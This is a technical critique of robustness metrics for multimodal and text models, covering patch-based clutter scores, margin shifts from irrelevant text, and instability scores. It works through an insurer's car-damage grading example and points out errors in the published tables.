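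| Benchmark | Accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Expected PCRI with no distraction | Lowest possible PCRI | Reported for Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 81.6% | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| RealWorldQA | 67.5% | −0.43 | −0.48 | −0.27 |
| MMStar | 55.9% | −0.71 | −0.79 | −0.39 |

The reported scores are all closer to zero than the calculation predicts for a model unaffected by clutter. They also fall in the predicted order, with the hardest benchmark the most negative. The comparison mixes two models, and a real model repeats some of its guesses, so the exact gaps mean little. Selection and accuracy could account for all three scores. This doesn't show that Qwen2-VL-2B ignores clutter, but the index alone can't show how much distraction contributed.

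Differences in accuracy also undermine the claim that PCRI is directly comparable across tasks and datasets. Dividing by P_whole removes the units of the score, so 0.6 and 60% give the same result, but it doesn't remove the effect of the chance level or the upper limit. A gain of 10 points gives a PCRI of −0.20 for a model that starts at 50% and −0.11 for one that starts at 90%, even though the same number of answers changed.

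### The comparison with people

Patel and colleagues also compared the models with people to learn whether a negative score is a fault or a natural result of the task. Three of the paper's authors answered 300 questions from AI2D, the set of school science diagrams, and 80 from RealWorldQA. They answered from patches, shown one at a time, and from the whole image, without seeing the models' outputs or the answer key.

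| Benchmark | People, whole image | People, patches | People's PCRI | Lowest PCRI people could have had | PCRI given for InternVL2.5-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 96.7% | 96.7% | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| RealWorldQA | 98% | 96% | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.29 |

The human results give little support to the paper's conclusion that people never do better with patches and that a negative PCRI is therefore unlike human behaviour. People were almost always right on the whole image, so even perfect answers on the patches would have given PCRI scores of only −0.03 and −0.02. The comparison could hardly have shown a benefit from patches, even if clutter does distract people. The difference on RealWorldQA is also tiny, at fewer than two of the 80 questions.

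Showing people the patches one at a time also isn't equivalent to giving a model one patch per query. Someone who has looked at all four quarters of a photo has, in effect, seen the whole photo, while a model starts afresh with each query.

The companion paper by Agarwal and colleagues provides a better test because it includes questions that people find difficult. Three of its authors answered questions from three benchmarks, using either the whole image or only the best-performing patch. The calculation of their PCRI below is not in the paper.

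| Benchmark | People, whole image | People, best patch | People's PCRI | Molmo-1B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 93% | 66% | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| AMBER | 80% | 82% | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| BLINK | 46% | 73% | −0.59 | −0.52 |

On BLINK, people did far better with the patch than with the whole image, and their PCRI was more negative than the model's. This contradicts the claim that such behaviour was never observed in people. Choosing the best patch in advance also points people to the part that matters, so the result probably doesn't mean that clutter distracts them badly. The results suggest that a negative PCRI is normal on questions that are hard with the whole image and easier with a hint about where to look. The sample was only three people, again the paper's authors, but it is enough to show that a negative score isn't always a flaw peculiar to models.

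### Other differences between a patch and a photo

Cutting up a photo can change the resolution of the model's input as well as the amount of clutter. For example, GPT-6 Astra's "high" setting shrinks a photo of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels to fit its block limit, but a quarter of the same photo is well within the limit and keeps its full size. The dent is then about 9% wider and taller in the patch than in the whole photo. If the model grades the patch correctly and the whole photo wrongly, the extra detail may be the reason.

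Patel and colleagues acknowledge that PCRI doesn't separate out the effects of resolution or image noise. *Res-Bench* (2025) treats resolution as a separate robustness problem and tests models on images of different sizes. A tester can keep the effect of resolution out of PCRI by shrinking each patch by the same factor as the whole photo. With a commercial model, this requires knowing how the service resizes images, and the provider may change those rules without notice.

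Where the grid divides the image also matters. People tend to put their subject in the middle of a photograph, and a 2 × 2 grid splits the middle among four patches. A 3 × 3 grid has a central patch, and Agarwal and colleagues found that this patch contributed more to the best results than any other. This may be one reason scores usually become more negative on the finer grid, along with the rise from four chances to nine. The paper on PCRI attributes the change to reduced distraction, but the change would occur even without that effect.

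A score near zero can therefore result from two large effects that cancel out. Suppose a grid cuts the door in half in 60 of 1,000 photos, and the model gets those wrong on every patch. In 60 other photos, removing the van lets the model correct a mistake. P_patch then equals P_whole and PCRI is zero, although the van changed 60 answers. Accuracy has the same weakness. A model that always answers "dent" also gets a PCRI of zero.

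According to the paper, a model with a score near zero "can be trusted to generalize across visual contexts". This claim is too strong, because a buyer would also need to know how many answers differed between the whole photos and the patches, and why.

### Errors in the published tables

The tables at the end of the paper don't always match the text, most importantly on captioning. The text attributes the scores of −0.49 and −0.75 to InternVL2.5-2B, one of the smallest models. The captioning table lists them under InternVL2.5-26B, one of the two models that the paper recommends as robust, and lists −0.10 and −0.13 for the 2B model.

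There are at least three possibilities:

- **The table is right.** InternVL2.5-26B then has the worst captioning score of the 16 models listed.
- **Someone swapped the two rows.** InternVL2.5-26B then scores −0.10 and −0.13, which puts it among the better half but well behind Qwen2-VL-72B, at −0.04 and +0.01.
- **The labels are in alphabetical order and the scores in order of size.** This would explain why the 2B model's scores appear beside "26B". The scores of InternVL2.5-26B would then be −0.39 and −0.56, the second worst in the table.

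Without the original data, a reader can't tell which is correct. In two of the three cases, a model the paper recommends for its robustness is among the worst at captioning.

The columns in the other three result tables also appear to be in the wrong order. Each table has a pair of columns for every benchmark, headed 2 × 2 and 3 × 3, but the numbers make more sense if all the 2 × 2 results come first, then all the 3 × 3 results. The difference is visible in the scores for the smallest Molmo model, because Agarwal and colleagues print scores for the same model with clear headings.

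| Benchmark and grid | As headed in the PCRI paper | After reordering | In the companion paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D, 2 × 2 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.224 |
| AI2D, 3 × 3 | −0.38 | −0.32 | −0.324 |
| BLINK, 2 × 2 | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.383 |
| BLINK, 3 × 3 | −0.30 | −0.52 | −0.516 |
| RealWorldQA, 2 × 2 | −0.27 | −0.22 | −0.222 |
| RealWorldQA, 3 × 3 | −0.46 | −0.31 | −0.315 |

Other results in the PCRI paper support this reading. Its comparison of grid sizes gives −0.516 for BLINK on a 3 × 3 grid, which matches the reordered column and not the printed one. The averages in its text also fit the reordered columns. For InternVL2.5-26B on multiple-choice questions, the text gives −0.036 and −0.079. The reordered columns give −0.035 and −0.078, while the printed headings give −0.06 and −0.09. The match also requires changing the sign of the ScienceQA scores, which are negative in the table and positive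 in the companion paper.

The mistake also affects the comparison with people. The paper gives InternVL2.5-1B scores of −0.23 on AI2D and −0.29 on RealWorldQA, but these appear to be its scores for BLINK and MMStar. The correct figures on a 3 × 3 grid are probably −0.22 and −0.31, so the error makes little difference to the comparison. It matters more to someone who looks up a particular benchmark. For example, the table seems to give Molmo a score of −0.17 on BLINK with the coarser grid, when the real score is probably −0.38.

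Other parts of the results are missing or contradictory:

- The multiple-choice table has no row for Qwen2-VL-72B, so a reader can't check the averages that support its high ranking.
- The captioning table leaves out both Phi-3 models and Pixtral-12B, although the caption of the matching chart mentions Pixtral's low scores.
- The text calls the scores on open questions uniformly positive, but 70 of the 152 scores in the table are negative. After reordering, ChartQA and TextVQA are positive for nearly every model, and GQA is negative for 18 of the 19.
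- Two scores on VizWiz, a set of questions asked by blind people, look like faults in the run. Janus-Pro-7B has −2.23, which is possible only if it scored 31% or less on whole images. Ovis1.6-Llama3.2-3B has exactly 1, so it scored nothing on any patch.

The averages for multiple-choice and yes/no questions probably survive these errors, because the text seems to use the correct columns. The ranking is less certain. Qwen2-VL-72B ranks well in captioning under either reading, but its multiple-choice results rest on two averages in the text. InternVL2.5-26B's rank depends heavily on the captioning rows. It has the best yes/no average on the finer grid, at −0.07, but seven other models fall between −0.09 and −0.11. They include Janus-Pro-7B, which the text describes as significantly affected across all tasks. The paper gives no confidence intervals for PCRI, so readers can't tell whether such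 small gaps are real. The conference's record of the paper by Patel and colleagues carried no correction in February 2026.

### A fairer version of the test

The insurer can keep the idea behind PCRI if it gives the model equally many chances with and without the rest of the photo. The simplest control is to ask about the whole photo four times, or nine for a 3 × 3 grid, and use the answer key to keep the best answer. The corrected index is:

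corrected PCRI = 1 − P_patch / P_control

where P_control is the score with the best of the repeated tries. The weakness of this control is that models often repeat themselves when the input stays the same, so four tries on one photo may offer fewer real chances than four different patches. Small changes that keep all the evidence, such as trimming a few pixels from the edge or listing the grades in a different order, would make the answers vary more.

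Another control uses patches from unrelated photos. The tester asks about the whole photo once, asks the same question about three patches from photos of other cars, and keeps the best of the four answers. The unrelated patches contain no evidence about the door, so this control measures how much a model gains from extra guesses. In the earlier example, a model with 60% accuracy that clutter doesn't affect would get P_control = 1 − 0.4 × 0.75³ = 0.83. This equals its P_patch, so the corrected index is zero, as it should be.

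Suppose the insurer tests both models on 1,000 photos with a 2 × 2 grid and gets these results:

| | Whole photo | Best patch | Control | PCRI | Corrected PCRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 97% | 96.5% | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Model B | 90% | 98% | 95.5% | −0.09 | −0.03 |

For Model A, nearly all of the apparent distraction comes from having extra chances. For Model B, a difference of 25 photos remains, which may be due to clutter. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the insurer can redraw the 1,000 photos at random many times, keeping all the results for each photo together, and recompute the corrected index each time. If the middle 95% of these index values includes zero, the test hasn't shown that the rest of the photo matters.

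The control is imperfect because other patches of the same photo may show a similar dent on another panel. They would then lead to the right grade for the wrong reason more often than a patch of an unrelated car would, so the corrected score can still be slightly too negative. The control also doesn't remove the upper limit on accuracy. If Model A were right on 99% of the whole photos, at most ten photos in 1,000 could improve, and the insurer would need harder photos to learn much.

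With 300 photos and a 2 × 2 grid, this control brings the total to 2,400 calls per model: 300 for the whole photos, 1,200 for their patches and 900 for the unrelated ones. A 3 × 3 grid requires 5,400 calls.

The insurer can avoid the problem by having staff mark the named panel in each photo before any model sees it. It then compares one answer from the marked area with one answer from the whole photo, without using the answer key to choose either. Patel and colleagues reject cropping around objects because it introduces biases and is impractical on a large scale. The objection is fair for 15 public benchmarks with thousands of images, but marking a door takes a few seconds, and 300 photos would take less than an afternoon. The area should include the whole panel and a margin around it, so the model can still tell which panel it is. The shape of the crop may still show the model where to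 look, which is why cropping can also serve as a remedy in use.

The marked-area test is the best of these for the insurer's damage grades, because each photo has one named panel. The corrected index is more useful for a large benchmark in which nobody has marked the relevant regions. The index as published is a reasonable way to find questions that need the whole image, but a buyer shouldn't choose between two models by their negative scores. Patel and colleagues report that they used it to choose a model for a closed beta launch, but because of how the index is calculated, it is unclear whether the chosen model was less sensitive to clutter or just more accurate on the questions used to compute it.

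## Scoring sensitivity to irrelevant text

PCRI gives a model extra chances at each question, which makes distraction hard to separate from luck. A test with irrelevant text can avoid this problem by asking each question once with the text and once without it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four small downloadable models in *When Irrelevant Text Matters* and found a simple formula for how the text shifts a model's confidence. The formula is useful, but the phrase that introduced the text caused some of the effect.

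### A random sentence beside the image

The researchers took yes/no questions from four benchmarks. POPE's questions are about whether an object is in the picture. AMBER also covers attributes and relations, MME covers a broad mix that includes counting and reading, and GQA tests reasoning about a scene. For each question, the researchers drew a random sentence of 13 to 30 words from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They excluded sentences that contained words such as "yes" or "no" and sentences that an image-matching program rated as related to the picture.

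Each model answered under three conditions:

- **No text:** the image and the question.
- **Neutral text:** the sentence follows the question.
- **Related framing:** the sentence follows the question, after the phrase "The following caption is possibly related to the image".

The models always chose the most probable next token, so almost none of the flips come from random sampling. The table gives the results for MME's 2,374 questions, with changes in percentage points.

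| Model | Accuracy, no text | Change, neutral | Change, related framing | Flips, neutral | Flips, related framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.5% | +0.1 | −0.9 | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 79.9% | −10.6 | −20.8 | 20.5% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.6% | +0.2 | −27.5 | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 87.9% | −3.1 | −3.7 | 7.8% | 7.9% |

On a yes/no question, every flip turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. LLaVA flipped 9.0% of its answers, therefore correcting about 108 and getting about 106 newly wrong, so its accuracy rose by 0.1 points.

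The neutral text hardly changed Qwen2-VL-7B's answers, but the related framing changed 42% of them, nearly all from "yes" to "no". On questions whose correct answer was "yes", the model's accuracy fell from 90.6% without text to 21.1% with the framing. A claims model that behaved this way would miss almost four in five damaged panels.

The framing had much less effect on LLaVA and InternVL3, and the changes were smaller on the other benchmarks. On POPE, for example, Qwen2-VL-7B flipped on 11.6% of questions with the framing. The result still matters to an insurer because a claims prompt naturally presents the customer's letter as related to the photo.

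### Decision margins and the fitted line

To find out which answers flip, Wang and colleagues computed a decision margin for each question, using natural logarithms:

m = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A positive margin means "yes" and a negative one "no". If a model gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20%, the margin is log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. The researchers then plotted the margin with the added text, m_c, against the margin without it, m_0. The points lay close to a straight line:

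m_c = a × m_0 + b

For LLaVA on POPE, the slope a is about 0.55 and the intercept b is about −1.05. Suppose the insurer asks a model with this slope and intercept whether the hatchback's rear left door is damaged, and adds an irrelevant sentence to the question.

| "Yes" without the text | m_0 | m_c | "Yes" with the text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.57 | 64% | Stays "yes" |
| 80% | 1.39 | −0.29 | 43% | Flips to "no" |
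| 30% | −0.85 | −1.52 | 18% | Stays "no" |
| 2% | −3.89 | −3.19 | 4% | Stays "no" |

The boundary between the two answers is where m_c equals zero, so m_0 = −b / a = 1.05 / 0.55 = 1.91, which corresponds to a probability of 87%. Any "yes" that the model gave with less than 87% probability therefore becomes "no", and every "no" stays "no".

The paper's main text presents this line as the result for neutral text, but its appendix lists the same values for the related framing. The appendix's values for neutral text are 0.71 and −1.24, which put the boundary at 85%.

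The flip rates also differ between parts of the paper. With the related framing, LLaVA flips on 5.7% of AMBER questions in the main results but on 29.1% in the margin analysis. The main results count changes in the model's written answers, while the margin analysis seems to count changes in the sign of the margin. Wang and colleagues report that the two methods agree on more than 90% of answers. If that held both with and without the added text, the flip rates could differ by at most 20 points. The actual gap is 23.4 points, so the two analyses probably also used different prompts or scoring. A buyer should count written answers, because customers receive those.

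### Why the points lie near a line

Wang and colleagues derive the line from the way added tokens take attention away from the original ones. For one attention step, let Z_O be the sum of exp(score) over the original tokens and Z_C the same sum over the added ones. The original tokens keep this share of the attention:

λ = Z_O / (Z_O + Z_C)

The step's output is a weighted average of what it draws from each token. With the text added, it becomes λ times the old output plus (1 − λ) times the output from the added text alone. If the rest of the model turns this output into a margin in a roughly linear way, the margin is also a weighted average:

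m_c ≈ λ × m_0 + (1 − λ) × m_text

m_text is the margin that the added text would produce alone. The slope a is λ, and the intercept b is (1 − λ) × m_text. In the example, the original tokens keep 55% of the attention and m_text is −1.05 / 0.45 = −2.33, or about 91% for "no". The text moves every margin towards −2.33, so the strongest "no" in the table became slightly weaker.

The derivation is approximate because it assumes that the original tokens' scores stay the same when the irrelevant text is added, and that everything after the attention step is linear. A real model has many layers of attention with non-linear steps between them, so it has no single λ. A single line also requires λ and m_text to be similar for every question.

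Under the paper's derivation, longer text should add to Z_C and lower the slope, but in the paper's results the slope rose slightly, from 0.70 with short sentences to 0.74 with long ones. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), which studies language models without images, links the harm to specific parts of the attention mechanism that respond to irrelevant text. This suggests that the amount of added text may matter less than how strongly a few components react to it.

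### The introduction and the position of the text

Wang and colleagues also used LLaVA on POPE to separate the effect of the sentence from that of the phrase introducing it. These flip rates come from the margin analysis.

| Added to the prompt | Flips |
|---|---|
| "Possibly related" phrase with no sentence, after the question | 13.5% |
| "Possibly related" phrase and sentence, after the question | 16.5% |
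| Neutral phrase with no sentence, after the question | 6.7% |
| Neutral phrase and sentence, after the question | 14.5% |
| "Possibly related" phrase and sentence, before the question | 3.7% |

The phrase "possibly related" flipped 13.5% of answers even when no caption followed it, and adding the caption raised this by only 3 percentage points. The prompt's wording therefore accounts for most of the apparent sensitivity to irrelevant text in this setting. With the neutral phrase, the caption accounted for more of the flips.

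The position of the text mattered even more. Wang and colleagues put the text after the question because many systems add retrieved material there. An insurer should test the order its own system uses, and include a copy with the introduction ("The customer also wrote:") followed by harmless filler.

### What the slope and intercept tell a tester

The slope measures how much of the original difference in confidence between questions remains after the text is added, and the intercept gives the direction in which the text shifts the model when it was undecided. With an intercept of −1.05, a 50% probability of "yes" falls to 26%. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 would mean that the text has no effect on average, though individual answers could still change.

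A tester needs both the shift and the change of scale. On held-out POPE questions with neutral text, a line using both predicted the new margins with an average error of 0.52, compared with 0.93 for the shift alone and 1.25 for the change of scale alone.

The line also helps in choosing test photos. With the related framing, LLaVA changed its answer on 42.2% of the POPE questions where it had been least confident and 0.1% of the questions where it had been most confident. This supports the earlier advice to include difficult photos.

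Whether irrelevant text shifts a model toward positive or negative answers depends on the answer words. When Wang and colleagues asked LLaVA for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", the slope stayed below 1 but the intercept became positive. With the related framing, the share of positive answers on POPE rose from 44.1% to 86.6%. The same irrelevant sentence could therefore make a claims model miss damage or report damage that isn't there, depending on the answer words in the prompt.

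To check their interpretation of the slope, the researchers replaced the irrelevant sentence with one that correctly stated whether the object was present (supporting) or one that stated the opposite (conflicting).

| Added text | Slope | Intercept | Average shift when "yes" is right | Average shift when "no" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.63 | −0.29 | −0.94 | +0.61 |
| Irrelevant | 0.55 | −1.05 | −1.96 | +0.16 |
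| Conflicting | 0.37 | −1.23 | −2.63 | +0.59 |

The slopes are in the expected order, which Wang and colleagues take as support for their view that the slope measures how well the model preserves its visual judgement. But the order is partly built into the test. Supporting text favours the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", which would make the line steeper even if the model's use of the image did not change.

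A true statement that the object was present made LLaVA less confident in "yes", by 0.94 on average. When the object was absent, a true statement and a false one moved the margin by almost the same amount. LLaVA seems to have reacted to the presence of a caption at least as much as to its meaning.

### Reversing the shift

If the line is known, a tester can undo it:

corrected margin = (m_c − b) / a

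In the example, the margin of −0.29 becomes (−0.29 + 1.05) / 0.55 = 1.38, which restores the original "yes" margin apart from rounding. Using the related framing, Wang and colleagues fitted the line for LLaVA on part of each benchmark and applied the correction to the rest.

| Benchmark | Accuracy lost with the text (points) | Accuracy still lost after correction (points) | Flips, with text | Flips, corrected |
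|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 8.1 | 1.5 | 16.6% | 6.1% |
| AMBER | 7.8 | 3.0 | 29.2% | 13.6% |
| MME | 10.2 | 2.2 | 30.2% | 12.6% |
| GQA | 4.0 | 0.9 | 36.3% | 14.8% |

A line fitted on POPE also reduced flips on the other three benchmarks, to between 12.8% and 14.7%. The distortion is therefore fairly regular for this model and prompt.

Dividing by a positive slope can change the corrected confidence but never the sign of the margin, so the corrected answer is "yes" whenever m_c is above b. In the example, the system would answer "yes" whenever its probability was above 26% instead of 50%.

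An insurer would have little direct use for the correction. It applies only when the added text is irrelevant, and staff who know the text is irrelevant can leave it out. If a letter is relevant, the correction could cancel real evidence. Wang and colleagues present the correction as a test of whether the line captures the effect.

### Weaker fits and other tasks

The line fits worst where the effect is largest. Its R², the share of the variation in the new margins that it explains, is 0.90 for LLaVA on POPE but 0.42 for Qwen2-VL-7B on MME, where 42% of answers flip. The slope and intercept would therefore describe that model's behaviour poorly.

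On more realistic tasks, the fit varied and accuracy usually fell less. With irrelevant retrieved passages, R² ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 and accuracy fell by at most 1.9 points. With the history of a different conversation, R² ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 and accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.7 points. With irrelevant text added to a set of everyday visual questions, R² ranged from 0.58 to 0.92. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, accuracy fell by at most 5.3 points, so the collapse on MME is a poor predictor of performance on the insurer's four damage grades.

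Irrelevant text may affect file notes differently, by making them less complete. LLaVA's image descriptions were less than a quarter as long when the prompt included an irrelevant sentence. They contained fewer invented details, but they also left out more of what was in the picture.

### Tests on newer models

No published test of this kind seems to cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The closest evidence is from *MoGround* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 with captions that don't contain the answer. Of the answers each model got right with the image alone, 9.1% of Gemini's and 11.7% of Claude's became wrong when the caption was added, compared with an average of 27.4% for seven small open models.

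These figures come from only 63 questions about images, so Gemini lost about 5 of its 55 right answers and Claude about 7 of its 60. Two of the small open models lost 11.3%, about the same as Claude. A person wrote the captions to steer models towards a wrong option, so they are more like the old repair in the customer's letter than a random sentence.

On a larger set of 2,067 image questions, adding ordinary captions made the open models lose an average of 7.8% of their right answers. Content-free filler of the same length made them lose 3.6%, so almost half of the effect did not depend on the caption's content. The margin without the caption also predicted which answers would change. In at least 87% of random comparisons between a question whose answer changed and one whose answer didn't, the changed one had the smaller margin. This supports the boundary explanation on multiple-choice questions.

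Zhou and colleagues found that more accurate models lost fewer of their right answers to this kind of distraction. Across 70 combinations of model, subject and input type, the correlation between accuracy and these losses was −0.90. A buyer who already knows a model's accuracy may therefore learn little more from this score. However, *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested reasoning models and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest without distractors, lost more accuracy when they were added than some weaker models did.

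The effect of added text on accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text. *When Helpful Text Hurts* (Le, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) kept the image, question and options fixed and changed only the added text. Irrelevant Wikipedia text had a mild effect, while text that contradicted the image and favoured a particular wrong option lowered accuracy by up to 53.1 points. A claims model that passes a test with random sentences could therefore still fail when the text contradicts the image.

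Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other models on strange images paired with irrelevant sentences. GPT-5.1 scored 49.5 points higher when it described the image before receiving the sentence and then answered in a second call. This gain doesn't measure the harm from the sentence, because the second call may help in other ways. The questions are also awkward. One asks what food people usually heat in a microwave, and "ice cream" counts as correct because the picture shows it.

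### Working without token probabilities

Computing a margin requires the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which many commercial services don't provide. Reasoning models don't support them, according to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off, but not when the request also required a fixed output format. A company that relies on reasoning or a fixed output format may therefore be unable to compute margins for the system it will use.

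The insurer can still count flips from the answers alone. It can also estimate a margin by asking the same question repeatedly at temperature 1, where the model gives each answer about as often as its probabilities predict. If 17 of 20 answers are "yes", the estimated margin is log(17 / 3) = 1.73. For a model with LLaVA's line, that is below the boundary of 1.91, so an irrelevant sentence would probably flip the answer. It takes 22 "yes" answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that the probability of "yes" is above 87%, the level that corresponds to this boundary. That is too many repeats for every claim, but testing a sample of 50 photos would show how many of the model's "yes" answers are weak enough to be at risk.

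## Counting changed answers and the worst-hit cases

Repeated runs work for any question with a right answer, not only yes/no questions. If a model grades the same photo 20 times and is right 17 times, its success on that photo is 0.85, and the insurer can check how much this figure changes when a van appears in the background. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) proposes two scores based on such changes. Instability (INS) is the average size of the change in per-question success, in either direction, when a tester adds irrelevant context. Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss of success among the questions hurt most, usually the worst tenth. The study used only text, so its results provide little direct evidence about photos, but the scores work for any kind of input.

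### How to compute the scores

Let s₀ be a model's success on a question without irrelevant context, and s₁ to s_M its success with each of M different contexts. The change for that question is:

Δ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M − s₀

With N questions, and m questions in the worst tail:

average change = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

INS = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

WTD = −(sum of the m lowest values of Δ) / m

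Suppose the insurer has five photos and one distractor, the wrecked van.

| Photo | Success without van | Success with van | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Average success is 0.72 with or without the van, so the average change is 0. INS is (0.6 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.24. The worst fifth is just the first photo, so WTD is 0.6.

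INS doesn't show whether the changes help or hurt, but a tester can work that out from the average change:

average gain = (INS + average change) / 2

average loss = (INS − average change) / 2

Here the loss and the gain are both 0.12. If the average change had been −0.10 with the same INS, the loss would have been 0.17 and the gain 0.07.

The earlier test with 1,000 photos is a special case because model A graded each photo only once with the van and once without, so its success on each version was either 0 or 1. Its answers went from right to wrong on 40 photos and from wrong to right on 38, so INS is 78 / 1,000 = 0.078, the same as the share of outcomes that changed. The worst tenth is 100 photos, which include all 40 that went from right to wrong, so WTD is 40 / 100 = 0.40.

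Both scores average over the contexts before making any comparison, which can hide changes. If a van raises success on a photo from 0.5 to 1.0 and a skip full of scrap lowers it to 0, the average is still 0.5, so Δ is zero and the photo looks stable. An insurer should therefore compute the scores separately for each kind of distractor. Like accuracy, both scores stay the same when the model changes from one wrong grade to another.

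### The noise floor

If a model grades a photo correctly half the time and the insurer tests it 20 times with the van and 20 times without, the two success rates will differ by 12.5 points on average through chance alone. INS ignores the sign of the change, so it counts this difference as instability.

WTD has a worse problem because it picks the questions with the largest apparent losses, and some of those losses are due to chance. PCRI has the same problem when it keeps the best patch of each image.

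Zhang and colleagues estimate the noise floor by randomly redrawing answers to every question from the 20 runs without context. They treat some of these answers as if they came from the test with context, then compute INS and WTD. They do this 1,000 times and subtract the average from the observed scores. The table shows the effect in percentage points for two models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

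| Model | INS observed | INS floor | INS corrected | WTD observed | WTD floor | WTD corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 |

About half of GPT-5.5's apparent instability was noise. A supplier that reports scores from only a few runs, without correcting for noise, could make a stable model look alarmingly unstable.

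The subtraction is only a rough correction. If success on a question really falls by 60 points, chance is as likely to shrink the observed fall as to enlarge it, so subtracting a floor removes too much. For WTD, Zhang and colleagues also tried a cleaner method, using half of the runs to find the worst tenth and the other half to measure it. This gave 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 29.0 for GPT-5.4, slightly more than the corrected figures.

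### Questions after 10,000 tokens of gibberish

The researchers wanted context that could not contain a clue, so they made up words such as "grfogdm" and "pufozu" from random letters. They built ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each and put them in front of questions from four text benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions
- SimpleQA, short factual questions
- Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions written by experts

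The study used 500 questions from each dataset except GPQA, which supplied 190. Eight models answered every question 20 times without context and 20 times with context, twice for each of the ten contexts. Reasoning was turned off, or set to its lowest level in models that always reason.

The table gives noise-corrected results for three of the eight models. Accuracy is in per cent and the other columns are in percentage points.

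| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without context | Average change | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| | Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| | Mistral Large 3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5.5 | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
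| | GPT-5.4 | 31.0 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| | Mistral Large 3 | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 was one point more accurate than GPT-5.5, but its losses in the worst tenth were more than twice as large. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this difference in losses, which is unlikely to be due to chance because the 95% confidence intervals of the uncorrected WTD scores don't overlap (28.8 to 44.8 for GPT-5.4 and 14.8 to 26.6 for GPT-5.5). The intervals do overlap on GPQA, and GPT-5.4 looks slightly steadier on SimpleQA, so a ranking on one task may not hold on another.

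Mistral Large 3 lost 3.6 points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro overall, but its success rate on the 50 worst-affected questions fell by an average of 47.3 points. For an insurer, the equivalent cases would be customers whose grade depends on the rest of their letter.

Accuracy can rise even when instability is high. The highest INS in the study, 13.6 points, was for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, where adding meaningless text raised accuracy by 8.5 points. By the formulas above, these figures imply a gain of about 11 points and a loss of about 2.5. It is hard to see why meaningless text should help with science questions, and an insurer couldn't count on the same gain with real letters.

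Some of the changed answers are simple arithmetic mistakes, which matter in tasks such as adding up a repair estimate. In one run without added text, GPT-5.4 first gave 19 as the answer to 22 / 2 + 9, then corrected itself to 20. In a run with the gibberish, it added 11 and 9 and stayed with 19. On MMLU-Pro questions where GPT-5.4's success rate dropped by more than 20 points, a model classified 61.6% of the new errors as calculation mistakes.

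### Which questions change

The text results suggest that the insurer couldn't use a list of risky photos collected from one model to check the next. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' per-question changes averaged 0.00. Any two models' lists of the 50 worst-hit questions had about 8 in common, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

Noise can't explain this lack of overlap. Zhang and colleagues split each model's runs in half and found that its changes in the two halves correlated at 0.60 to 0.87 on MMLU-Pro. Each model therefore has its own set of vulnerable questions, which stays fairly constant if the model and context don't change.

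Answers to badly worded questions were no more likely to change than answers to clear ones. Answers changed more when the model was already unsure, with a correlation of 0.21, but the model's uncertainty didn't predict whether the context would help or hurt. The correlation fits the earlier finding that answers with small decision margins flip most easily, although the link here is much weaker.

The amount and type of context also matter. Even ten tokens of gibberish had an effect. GPT-5.4's WTD kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Ten tokens and 10,000 tokens mostly affected different questions (the changes correlated at 0.08 for GPT-5.4 and 0.24 for GPT-5.5). An insurer that tests a model with one added sentence therefore learns little about how it will handle ten-page letters.

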